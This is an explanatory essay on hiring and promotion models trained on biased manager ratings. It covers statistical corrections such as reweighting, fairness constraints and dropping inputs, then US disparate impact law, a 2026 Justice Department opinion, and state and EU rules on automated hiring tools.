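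They assume that the true labels meet a fairness condition chosen by the builder, for example that equal shares of men and women have good labels. They also assume that the people who wrote the labels were trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the truth as they could be while containing that much bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under these assumptions, if the condition is equal shares, the bias multiplies the odds of a good label by the same factor for every member of a group.

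Suppose managers halve women's odds of getting a "good" label. A woman with a 50 percent chance of being good has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 2, so she gets the label only a third of the time. To correct this, the builder gives women labelled "good" a weight of 2/3 and other women a weight of 1/3. Among women like her, the two labels then carry equal total weight, and the model learns the correct 50 percent.

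In practice the builder doesn't know the factor and has to search for it:

1. Train the model with equal weights.
2. Compare the share of each group that the model predicts to be good.
3. If women's share is too low, increase the weight of women labelled "good" and reduce the weight of the other women.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the shares match.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, for which they knew the correct labels. They picked 20 percent of the training pictures at random and relabelled them all as "2". A model trained on these labels identified 88.2 percent of new digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 percent, close to the 97.9 percent that a model reached with the true labels. But the researchers had given the method the correct share of 2s, one tenth, whereas an employer doesn't know what share of women are good at their jobs.

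Their tests on data about people are less informative. On the Adult census data, the method nearly eliminated the gap in predictions between groups but raised the error rate from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. Those errors are disagreements with the recorded labels, which a successful correction should also produce, so the result can't show whether the predictions moved closer to the truth. The error rate rose more on other datasets. It went from 12 to 30 percent on data about crime rates in different communities, and from 31 to 43 percent on the COMPAS data about reoffending when the model could not see group membership.

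If the fairness condition is false, the method introduces bias. Suppose 30 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in the records are truly good, because the firm hired women more strictly. Reweighting stops when the shares match, so it leaves the women underrated. The method also fails if the factor varies, for example if managers underrate women as team leaders but not as analysts. Using one factor for all women then corrects the leaders' ratings too little and the analysts' ratings too much.

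### Fairness constraints on biased labels

A builder can instead add a rule that the trained model must satisfy. This normally reduces accuracy somewhat, but Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that the right rule can make a model more accurate when the labels are biased. One of their motivating examples is a résumé-scoring system trained on a biased hiring manager's old scores.

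The part of their theory that fits ratings best assumes that managers label some good women "not good" at random and make no other biased mistakes. The *equal opportunity* requirement is that the model select the same share of women as of men among workers labelled "good". Because the mislabelling is random, the women still labelled "good" are typical of all good women, so the best possible selection rule meets the requirement even on the biased data. To meet the requirement, a model that rejects all women would have to reject all men too, which would produce many errors among the men, whose labels are correct.

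The method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e] > 0

Here r is the proportion of past workers who are women, m is the proportion of good female workers whom managers mislabel, and e is how often the best possible rule is wrong about a worker.

The value of e matters in hiring because applications predict performance poorly. If a model's scores correlate with performance at 0.3, it correctly sorts workers into the better and worse halves only about 60 percent of the time, so e is about 0.4. The condition then simplifies to r × m < 1/6. If half of the past workers are women, the method can tolerate managers mislabelling up to a third of the good women workers. Past that limit, the constrained model that best fits the biased labels rejects everybody. Without the constraint, the model would start rejecting all women once managers mislabelled a sixth of the good ones.

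*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that this limit is exact when e is the same for all workers. It also shows that the guarantee holds when some workers are harder to predict than others, if e stands for the highest error rate and both groups still contain the same share of good workers.

The assumption that managers' errors are random is the one most likely to fail. Managers probably recognize outstanding women but overlook those who are merely good. Suppose half of the good workers of each sex are outstanding, and the best rule selects 80 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest. Also suppose managers correctly label all the good men and all the outstanding women, but only a fifth of the other good women.

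| | Good men | Good women |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, labelled "good" | 50 | 50 |
| Others labelled "good" | 50 | 10 |
| Selected by the best rule, of those labelled "good" | 60 of 100 | 44 of 60 |
| Share selected | 60% | 73% |

The best rule now appears to favor women, although it selects 60 percent of the good workers of each sex. To satisfy the constraint, which is meant to protect women, the model has to select fewer women or more men.

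Other constraints need different conditions. Equalized odds also applies to workers labelled "not good". Some women with that label are good workers whom the best rule selects, so the rule appears to select too many "not good" women and fails the test. Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity with an example where half of the good women are missing from the data, so the best rule selects a third of the recorded women and half of the men. Mislabelling alone doesn't cause this gap in selection rates, because changing a woman's label doesn't change whether the rule selects her.

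Missing workers can also defeat reweighting. In another of their examples, 30 of 120 women are good workers, the same proportion as among men. Two-thirds of the other 90 never enter the data, perhaps because the firm was strict when hiring women, and managers mislabel half of the good ones. The records then contain 60 women, of whom 15, or a quarter, are labeled good. The share is the same among men, so a builder who compares the two finds nothing to correct. Equal opportunity can still recover the best rule, within limits like those above.

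Both methods work best when the model can use sex or infer it from detailed inputs. Whether an employer may lawfully correct a model by group is a separate question.

### Leaving out inputs that mainly predict the bias

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer a correction that doesn't require an estimate of b. The builder asks how each input is related to the rating and to true performance, among people who are alike on all the other inputs. If one relationship is positive and the other negative, the model will generally predict performance better without that input. (The proof for this simple version requires the model's prediction to be linear in the input.)

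Inputs of this kind can easily arise in a promotion model that uses last year's rating. Suppose managers underrate women by 0.4 each year, performance is stable, and 65 percent of the variation in ratings within each sex reflects performance. If a woman and a man received the same rating last year, she performs better on average by 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, because her manager underrated her. Next year another manager will underrate her by 0.4 again, so her expected rating is 0.14 below his. An input that reveals sex therefore lowers her predicted rating even though she is the better worker. The model underestimates her relative to him by 0.40 with that input and by 0.26 without it.

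Leaving inputs out reduces the harm but doesn't restore the correct prediction, and in the example most of the bias remains.

The builder can calculate how an input relates to the rating, but usually has to assume how it relates to performance. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people, too few to train a model but enough to choose its inputs. A builder without such measurements can simulate performance under several plausible assumptions and check whether the same inputs fail each time.

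Researchers tested the effect of leaving inputs out on a synthetic version of the hospital data, released to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted future costs from 150 inputs, and another used only 128, leaving out demographic details and past costs. At every program size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases. Past costs had helped the larger model predict the flawed target. Last year's ratings could similarly help a promotion model predict biased ratings.

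If the builder is wrong and the ratings contain only random noise, leaving out useful inputs makes the model worse. Sometimes correcting for a biased input takes more information about group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college whose applicants submit recommendation letters from racially biased teachers. A model given applicants' race can learn that some students get better college grades than their letters predict, and adjust for it. This works because the target, college grades, is measured separately from the letters. If the target came from the same biased teachers, a model given race would learn to repeat their bias.

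### Adding more labels

A common response to a model that does badly for one group is to collect more data about that group, which assumes that the new labels are fair. In Li and colleagues' census experiment, more data widened the true gap between men and women, but the true labels were simulated. They also ran a test with human raters, using 1,471 Twitter posts that had each been judged offensive or not by about ten people.

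Some raters tended to mark posts in African American English as offensive when they weren't. The researchers trained a model on the label from each post's most biased rater and treated an earlier majority vote as the truth. They trained it in rounds, each time adding labels for the posts it was least certain about. As the data grew, the difference in accuracy between dialects shrank toward zero when measured against the biased labels, but it widened when measured against the majority vote, which showed lower accuracy for posts in African American English.

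This is a deliberate worst case, so it doesn't show how often more data backfires. But a firm that hires more women and has the same managers rate them collects data in much the same way. It would learn more by having independent experts reassess some of the women it already employs.

### Correcting the worked example

The most direct correction is to add the estimated penalty back to women's ratings before training. In the worked example, the inputs explain 25 percent of the variance in sex, the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20 percent of men pass. If managers underrate women by b and the builder adds back c, the remaining gap in scores is 0.25 × (b − c).

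| True penalty (b) | Points added (c) | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 12% | 0.60 | Women |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.78 | Women |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 1.00 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.80 | Men |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 28% | 0.72 | Men |
| 0 | 0.4 | 31% | 0.65 | Men |

Overcorrecting by 0.2 does about as much harm to men as undercorrecting by 0.2 does to women. Adding no correction also assumes a value for b, namely zero.

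A cautious correction can be worth making even when b is uncertain. For racial bias in supervisor ratings, a plausible penalty was 0.05 to 0.10, but 0.28 was possible. If the builder adds 0.10 and the true penalty is 0.05, the impact ratio stays at 0.94, but the other group is now slightly behind. If the true penalty is 0.28, adding 0.10 raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.80.

Correcting for the average penalty can hide bias that varies by job. Suppose managers underrate women by 0.8 in one job and not at all in another, the two jobs have equal numbers of applicants, and the builder adds 0.4 to every woman's rating. Then 12 percent of women pass in the first job and 31 percent in the second, while 20 percent of men pass in each. Across both jobs, about 21 percent of women pass, for an impact ratio of 0.94. This pooled ratio is close to parity, although the model disadvantages women in one job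 and men in the other.

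## Judging a model under disparate impact law

An employer can break the law with a model trained on biased ratings even if nobody there meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact liability in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out far more Black workers than White ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that Title VII covers a practice's consequences as well as the motive behind it.

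Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

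The same opinion proposes a much narrower reading of all three steps, but no court has to follow it. This section first applies the established test to the model from the worked example. In that example, women and men are equally good at the job, managers rate women 0.4 standard deviations too low, and the model's inputs explain 25 percent of the variance in sex. The model passes 20 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.60.

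### Step one: a practice that causes a disparity

In this example, the practice is the model together with its cut-off. With a human recruiter, it is often hard to say which part of a decision kept women out. An algorithm's outputs are reproducible, as Kim and Eisler (2026) note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, so an investigator can measure its biases under controlled conditions. An expert for the women could run the same applications through the model again, then through a copy trained on ratings with the missing 0.4 added back. The share of women who pass would be 12 percent in the first run and 20 percent in the second. The women wouldn't need the second run to win step one, because they only have to show that the model screens out a larger share of women than of men, not why.

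An employee who misses a promotion can bring a disparate impact challenge against managers' reviews as well as the model trained on them. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had sought promotion four times and lost each time to a White colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. The court of appeals had ruled that a worker could challenge such a system only as disparate treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that disparate impact analysis can apply to subjective decisions. An employer therefore can't avoid disparate impact analysis by dropping its model and going back to managers' opinions.

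Candidates can challenge a disparity at one stage of hiring even if another stage offsets it. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency used a written exam that Black candidates failed more often than White ones, then promoted so many of the Black candidates who passed that Black candidates did better overall. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed challenge the exam. A firm would have the same trouble defending a screening model by hiring extra women at the interview stage. Nor could it safely rely on an average across jobs. When a uniform correction left a pooled ratio of 0.94, only 12 percent of women passed for the job with the harsher managers, and the women who applied for that job could ask a court to look at it alone.

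### The four-fifths rule

Many software vendors treat step one as simple arithmetic. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a practice has a disparate impact if its impact ratio is below 0.80. The example has an impact ratio of 0.60, so it fails the rule.

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued to explain how they would judge hiring tests. The agencies would generally see evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and would generally not see it if the ratio was higher. Employers didn't need to validate a test that had no adverse impact. Validation studies are complex and costly, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above four-fifths.

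The four-fifths rule was only ever a rule of thumb for enforcement, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. In court, a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 doesn't always establish disparate impact, nor does a higher ratio always clear the employer. Judges usually also ask whether the gap could have arisen by chance.

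The ratio alone can't answer that question. The table compares three groups of applicants, with equal numbers of men and women in each.

| Applicants of each sex | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | About one in a million |
| 1,000 | 200 | 165 | 0.825 | 4% |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, but a court might find the evidence too limited. The third passes the rule, yet its gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Raghavan and Kim point out, however, that with enough applicants, statistical tests detect even gaps too small to deserve a lawsuit.

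The ratio also depends on how many people the employer accepts. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer that hires 2 percent of White applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule, while one that hires 90 and 73 percent passes, though the second gap affects far more people. The model in the worked example would pass if the employer lowered the cut-off until 65 percent of the men and 52 percent of the women got through, even though the scores would be just as biased as before. If recruiters then interviewed only the highest-ranked applicants, down to the score that the top 5 percent of men reach, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's would be 0.48.

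Vendors that remove inputs until a model passes the four-fifths rule also choose the data they test it on. Raghavan and Kim describe how a firm could add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to that data, which would raise the ratio of selection rates without changing how the model treats real applicants. The same model can also pass in New York and fail in Atlanta because the applicants are different.

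Raghavan and Kim propose that audits also report the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score later get the same outcome regardless of group. All three measures compare predictions with labels, so biased ratings can make the model appear to favor the group it harms. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge this, and keep selection rates in the audit partly for that reason. They also suggest checking whether the best model for one group differs sharply from the best model for another. This check would flag the ratings in the example, but a real difference in performance could produce the same result.

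### Step two: validating a model against its own ratings

An employer usually defends a selection test by showing that people who score well on it go on to do the job well. That evidence is circular if managers' ratings are both the measure of job performance and the data the model learned from.

The table compares a model trained on the managers' ratings with one trained on ratings with the 0.4 added back. "Fair ratings" are the ones managers would give without the penalty, including the usual noise. The calculation assumes that there are equal numbers of women and men and that what the inputs reveal about performance is unrelated to what they reveal about sex.

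| How well the inputs reveal sex | Model trained on | Correlation with managers' ratings | Correlation with fair ratings | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of variance | Managers' ratings | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 25% of variance | Corrected ratings | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Completely | Managers' ratings | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Completely | Corrected ratings | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In both pairs, the biased model appears more valid than the fair one when the employer checks it against managers' ratings, but it predicts performance less well. The difference in apparent validity is small when the inputs contain little information about sex. When the inputs reveal sex completely, the model that excludes nearly all women has a validity of 0.35 against the ratings, compared with 0.29 for the fair model. An employer that used the ratings to choose between models would pick the worse predictor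 of performance in both pairs.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered supervisors' opinions as evidence of a test's validity. The case concerned a North Carolina paper mill that had reserved its skilled jobs for White workers until 1964. After that, the mill let Black workers transfer into those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, but few passed. Some White workers already in high-ranking jobs kept their positions even though they couldn't pass the tests.

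Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without him. The study compared the test scores of 105 workers, only four of them Black, with rankings that two supervisors gave each worker. The supervisors compared workers in pairs and decided which one "did a better job", even if the two held different jobs.

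The Court rejected the study. It called the supervisors' standard "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations", because nobody could tell what criteria they had used or whether they had all used the same ones. The Court also objected that the tests correlated with the rankings for some jobs but not others, that the study focused on senior jobs although the company used the tests for entry-level jobs, and that the workers studied were experienced and almost all White, unlike the applicants.

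A rating form with one question, such as "How would you rate the employee's performance?", has much the same fault as the mill's instructions because it lets each manager decide what performance means. An employer that validates a model against these ratings should expect a challenge based on Albemarle.

The decision only partly addresses label bias. The Court accepted that employers may use supervisors' rankings if they collect them carefully, and it objected to the mill's rankings because they were vague, without finding them prejudiced. Managers can still mark women down under a clear standard. The mill's tests also existed before anyone compared them with the rankings, so they could fail to predict the rankings, and for several groups of jobs they did. A model trained on ratings will seldom fail in this way, because training searches for whatever predicts the ratings.

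Section 1607.14(B) of the Guidelines, which covers studies that compare a test with job performance, requires employers to consider possible bias when they choose and apply a measure of performance. The EEOC's 2003 edition specifically addresses subjective evaluations: "supervisory rating techniques and instructions to raters should be carefully developed". Employers must also examine every measure for factors that would unfairly alter any group's scores. Under the section, bias is a particular concern when groups differ significantly on the measure. In the worked example, women's ratings are 0.4 below men's, so the employer would have to investigate the ratings before relying on a correlation of 0.30.

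Another part of the same section could mislead the employer. It describes a test as potentially unfair when one group scores lower and the difference does not appear in a measure of job performance. In the example, women's scores are 0.10 lower and their ratings are also lower, by 0.40, so the model seems fair. This comparison works only if someone has already examined the ratings for bias. The most convincing defense at step two would therefore include a second measure that the managers couldn't influence, such as sales against independently set goals or a blind reassessment of some workers.

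### Step three: a less discriminatory alternative

Even if the employer persuades the court that its model is job related, the women can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer women. Very few cases have succeeded this way, according to Raghavan and Kim, but it may be easier when the employer uses a model. Researchers have found that models trained for the same purpose can be about equally accurate but differ a lot in whom they select. Building on this finding, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to search for such alternatives before they use a model.

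The employer in the worked example has several alternatives to its current model. Removing inputs until the rest explain 10 percent of the variance in sex, instead of 25, raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.82. Training on corrected ratings raises the ratio to 1.00, though a correction that uses each worker's sex may create a disparate treatment problem. The employer could also train the model on a more direct measure of performance instead of ratings.

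The parties would then argue about whether the alternative is as good, which raises the same circularity. The corrected model does slightly worse than the original when measured by managers' ratings (0.28 against 0.30), but slightly better when measured by fair ratings (0.29 against 0.27). The women could lose over a difference that exists only because the managers' ratings are biased against women. To avoid this, they need independent evidence of performance, which usually only the employer has. They can demand its records once a suit is under way, but the ratings may be the only measure of performance in them.

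### Uber's stars and Workday's software

Thomas Liu, an Asian American driver in San Diego, sued Uber in a federal court in California in 2020. Uber had removed him from its platform in 2015 after his average rating fell below 4.6. He claimed that passengers gave lower ratings to drivers who were not White or who spoke with an accent, and that Uber's rating cut-off therefore had a disparate impact on them.

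The claim fits the three steps in principle, because the practice is a number applied to everyone. It is hard to prove, though, because a driver who sues must show that the cut-off removes more drivers of one race than another, and Uber holds the ratings. He must also show that Title VII covers him, since it protects employees and Uber has long treated its drivers as independent contractors. Liu v. Uber Technologies is not known to have produced a finding that the ratings were biased. Readers who want to rely on the case can check the court's docket for how it ended.

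The best-known case about hiring software is Mobley v. Workday, filed in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims go forward on the theory that a software vendor can be liable as the employers' agent, but she dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, and in July 2025 she extended it to people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software had a disparate impact.

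The public knows only part of what Workday's tools were trained to predict. Mobley alleges that one tool learns which candidates an employer disfavors and recommends fewer like them. If so, its target is the employer's own choices, as at St George's. Another feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job description, which requires no label from a manager. Neither account shows that Workday used performance ratings, so even a victory for Mobley might settle little about their use. The case matters more for vendors that do train on a client's reviews, because they may now have to defend the result themselves.

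### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, reports that he ordered agencies to repeal their disparate impact regulations and that the Justice Department soon repealed its own. The department's repealed rules applied to organizations that receive federal money, not to employers under Title VII. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its Guidelines, which do cover employers, were unconstitutional.

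The office's main argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its results by race, which is itself discrimination. The office cites Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after White candidates did better on it. In Albemarle, Justice Blackmun had similarly worried that rigid validation rules would push employers toward quotas. Vendors that rebuild a model until it passes a ratio test give the argument some support.

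To avoid striking down the statute, the office reads it as a way to detect hidden intent. On this reading, an employer is liable only when the circumstances make intentional discrimination likely, and three limits apply.

The first makes business necessity easy to prove. The office presumes that selection procedures are job related, and would hold an employer liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". It gives aptitude tests and SAT scores as examples of job-related procedures. A model that predicts managers' reviews would almost certainly qualify too. The employer in the worked example would win at step two without a validation study, and no one would have to ask whether its ratings were fair.

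The office also objects to the Guidelines' paperwork. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document when comparing a test with job performance. One is a full description of the performance measures and of how people observed, recorded and evaluated them. If a model was trained on reviews, an outsider could learn from that description how managers had arrived at the labels. The list does burden small firms, but abolishing all of it would remove the description requirement, which is the most important item for judging such a model.

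Under the second limit, the women must prove that the practice caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. Rerunning the model shows that it screens out more women. The employer could reply that the managers' reviews, a separate practice, are the real cause, and a platform could blame its customers. This reply is weak, because the model rejected these applicants and someone at the firm chose its target. But it would give the employer another chance to end the case early, because the office wants plaintiffs to state facts about causation in their first filing, before they can demand the employer's data.

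The third limit is that the alternative must work "just as well", taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. In the worked example, the difference between the corrected model's 0.28 and 0.30 would probably defeat the women's claim. Better rating forms, blind reassessments and work samples would also fail, because they all cost money.

In a footnote less favorable to companies that use customer ratings, the office writes that basing employment decisions on the racial preferences of clients, customers or coworkers is intentional race discrimination. That statement concerns disparate treatment, and it leaves open what happens when a company applies a cut-off to ratings it only suspects are prejudiced.

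The opinion does not cover age claims, including Mobley's. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims by older workers since 2005, and the office says these claims don't raise the same problems.

### Whether the opinion changes the law

On July 1, a group that included former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang published a reply, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the office relies heavily on a concurrence in Ricci that no other justice joined, and on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision about race and congressional districts. They also warn that disparate impact is one of the few rules that make employers check automated hiring tools.

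The critics have the stronger argument about step two. The statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and defines "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuading the court. A presumption that nearly every selection procedure is job related would shift most of that burden to the worker. Griggs is also hard to read as a case about hidden intent. The Court held Duke Power liable while accepting a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, although the Office of Legal Counsel says the company's history made such intent likely.

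The two sides are closer on the other steps. Workers already have to identify a specific practice, although the statute lets them challenge a whole process if its parts can't be separated. Some justices had also said before 1991 that cost matters in judging an alternative. But the office takes its phrase "equally effective" from Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), and in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision.

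None of this binds a court. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies, but it cannot amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state agencies can enforce their own laws. The current Supreme Court may agree with the office when a case reaches it, so an employer can't assume the established test will last. But an employer that stops validating its model now is relying on a legal change that hasn't happened.

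The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Workers whose complaints the agency closes can generally still sue, but they must find and pay for the statisticians that a case about a model requires.

The Guidelines were still in place in early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The EEOC rescinded two documents on June 30, but both concerned voluntary affirmative action. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, gives July 31 as the effective date and describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. A more important step came in October, when Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to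 rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

If the EEOC does withdraw the Guidelines, employers will lose the four-fifths rule as an official benchmark, and section 1607.14(B) will no longer require them to examine ratings for bias. Albemarle will remain a precedent, but employers would argue that its reasoning had lost some of its support because the Court relied on an earlier version of the Guidelines. The Court also objected that the standard was so vague that nobody knew what supervisors were ranking. That objection doesn't depend on a regulation, and a court could still apply it when interpreting the words "job related".

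### State, city and European rules

*Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey of 75 federal and state bills on AI discrimination, sorts them by whether they prohibit a use or regulate a tool's process, inputs or outputs. The difference matters when ratings are biased, because a rule about outputs may reveal a gap between groups without leading anyone to the ratings that produced it.

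| Place | Rules about training data | Rules about outcomes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, employment regulations | Employers keep automated-decision data for four years | Employers may not use a tool that discriminates | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 1, 2026 |
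| New York City, Local Law 144 | None | Yearly independent audit, with published impact ratios | Enforced since July 5, 2023 |
| Colorado, AI Act of 2024 | Developers describe the data and its known limits | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Postponed in 2025 to June 30, 2026; check for later changes |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers examine data for bias | Accuracy testing and human oversight | August 2, 2026 as adopted; check for postponement |

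California's record-keeping rule may be the most useful to someone who suspects biased labels. Employers must keep data used to develop or customize a tool for a particular employer, which should include a firm's own reviews if the model was trained on them. The regulations also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when a worker brings a claim, so an employer that has tested its ratings can cite that testing. Separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to notify applicants about automated hiring decisions from January 1, 2027.

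Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in these decisions. Its ban on using zip codes as a proxy removes one way a rating penalty can reach applicants. The ban does not cover the many other inputs that carry the same information, or the ratings themselves.

New York City's audit could understate the gap in the worked example. When a tool produces scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the overall median. If half of the applicants are women, 43.4 percent of the women and 56.6 percent of the men would score above it, so the published ratio would be 0.77. The ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.60. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to look at the labels. Passing the audit also doesn't protect an employer from a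 later discrimination suit, as Raghavan and Kim note.

Colorado's 2024 act went further. It required developers to tell employers about a tool's training data and risks of discrimination, and it required employers to assess the tool's impact. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect and continued to debate its contents, so an employer would need to check the current text before planning around it. State AI laws in general are also uncertain, because President Trump has pressed Congress to override them.

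The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating label bias. It classes hiring and promotion tools as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. A provider that trains on reviews would have to write down that it treats a manager's rating as a measure of performance, and a regulator could then check that claim. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2, 2027, so providers need to confirm which date applies.

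The act also lets providers process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they can't detect and correct bias without it. A vendor could then compare the ratings of workers from different ethnic groups without guessing each person's group from a name.

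## When using biased ratings becomes disparate treatment

Training a hiring model on biased ratings usually raises a question of disparate impact, because nobody at the firm meant to exclude anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues say it could also be disparate treatment "on certain assumptions", but they don't state those assumptions there. The plausible ones are that the employer chose the ratings to keep a group out, that it knew they were biased, that a supervisor acted from prejudice, that raters relied on stereotypes, or that the ratings express customers' prejudice.

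A worker has good reasons to prefer a disparate treatment claim. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact, and employers can't use business necessity as a defense to disparate treatment. *When Should Employers Be Liable for Factoring Biased Customer Feedback* (Flake, 2018) cites a study of three decades of disparate impact rulings in which plaintiffs won 25 percent of district court decisions, compared with about 35 percent in employment discrimination cases generally. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would sharply narrow disparate impact but leaves the ban on intentional discrimination intact.

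An employer that gives the model each applicant's sex already has a disparate treatment problem, because the model then explicitly treats men and women differently. The examples here therefore use the version of the worked example in which the employer deleted sex from the data, managers rate women 0.4 standard deviations too low, and 12 percent of women pass compared with 20 percent of men.

### Choosing a target to keep women out

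Suppose the firm could train its model on managers' ratings or on sales measured against independently set goals. An analyst reports that the ratings would produce an impact ratio of 0.60 and the sales figures a ratio of 1.00. The head of sales picks the ratings because he doesn't want more women on his team.

Barocas and Selbst use the term *masking* for the use of a neutral-looking model to hide deliberate discrimination. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim 2017) treats masking as ordinary disparate treatment in which the employer's pretext is a model's output. For decades, courts have examined whether an employer's neutral explanation hides discrimination, so the legal theory is secure.

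Now suppose the head of sales picks the ratings because sales figures leave out the time people spend training newcomers. The same model rejects the same women, but this choice is not masking. The Supreme Court drew the distinction in Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men, so legislators obviously knew whom the rule would exclude. The Court still upheld it, because a discriminatory purpose means choosing a rule at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but courts have also applied its distinction in employment cases.

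A firm's own files may show whether it had a discriminatory motive for choosing a training target. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer that says it chose on-time attendance because it values attendance above everything else. If years of annual reviews and promotions show that the firm paid attendance little attention, the explanation looks false. Investigators can also compare the chosen target with the available alternatives. Choosing a target that excludes unusually many women isn't proof of a bad motive, but the firm will have to explain why it preferred that target.

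An employer could also rig the training data. In another of their examples, a firm deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while, so that a model trained on the results will predict that minority workers perform badly. A firm could do the same with ratings by collecting them only from departments whose managers rate women most harshly.

Barocas and Selbst think discrimination by such models is almost always unintentional. If they are right, masking is one of the least common cases, though it is the clearest legally.

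### Knowing that the ratings are biased

Suppose the head of sales has nothing against women. Before training the model, the firm asked outside experts to reassess a sample of workers with the names removed. The experts agreed with the managers about the men but rated the women 0.4 standard deviations higher than the managers had. The firm trains on the managers' ratings anyway, because reassessing everyone would cost too much.

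Under *Feeney*, the firm's best argument is that it used the ratings because they were cheap, in spite of knowing that the model would pass fewer women. If awareness of the consequences were enough, a disparate impact case would become a disparate treatment case as soon as the employer looked at its selection rates.

The women can reply that this firm knows part of each woman's label is a deduction her manager made because she was a woman. The Massachusetts legislators knew that few women had served in the military, but military service was a real fact about a candidate. The 15 points that St George's program could take off an applicant with a non-European name were still a penalty, even though Franglen had taken his rules from his colleagues' choices.

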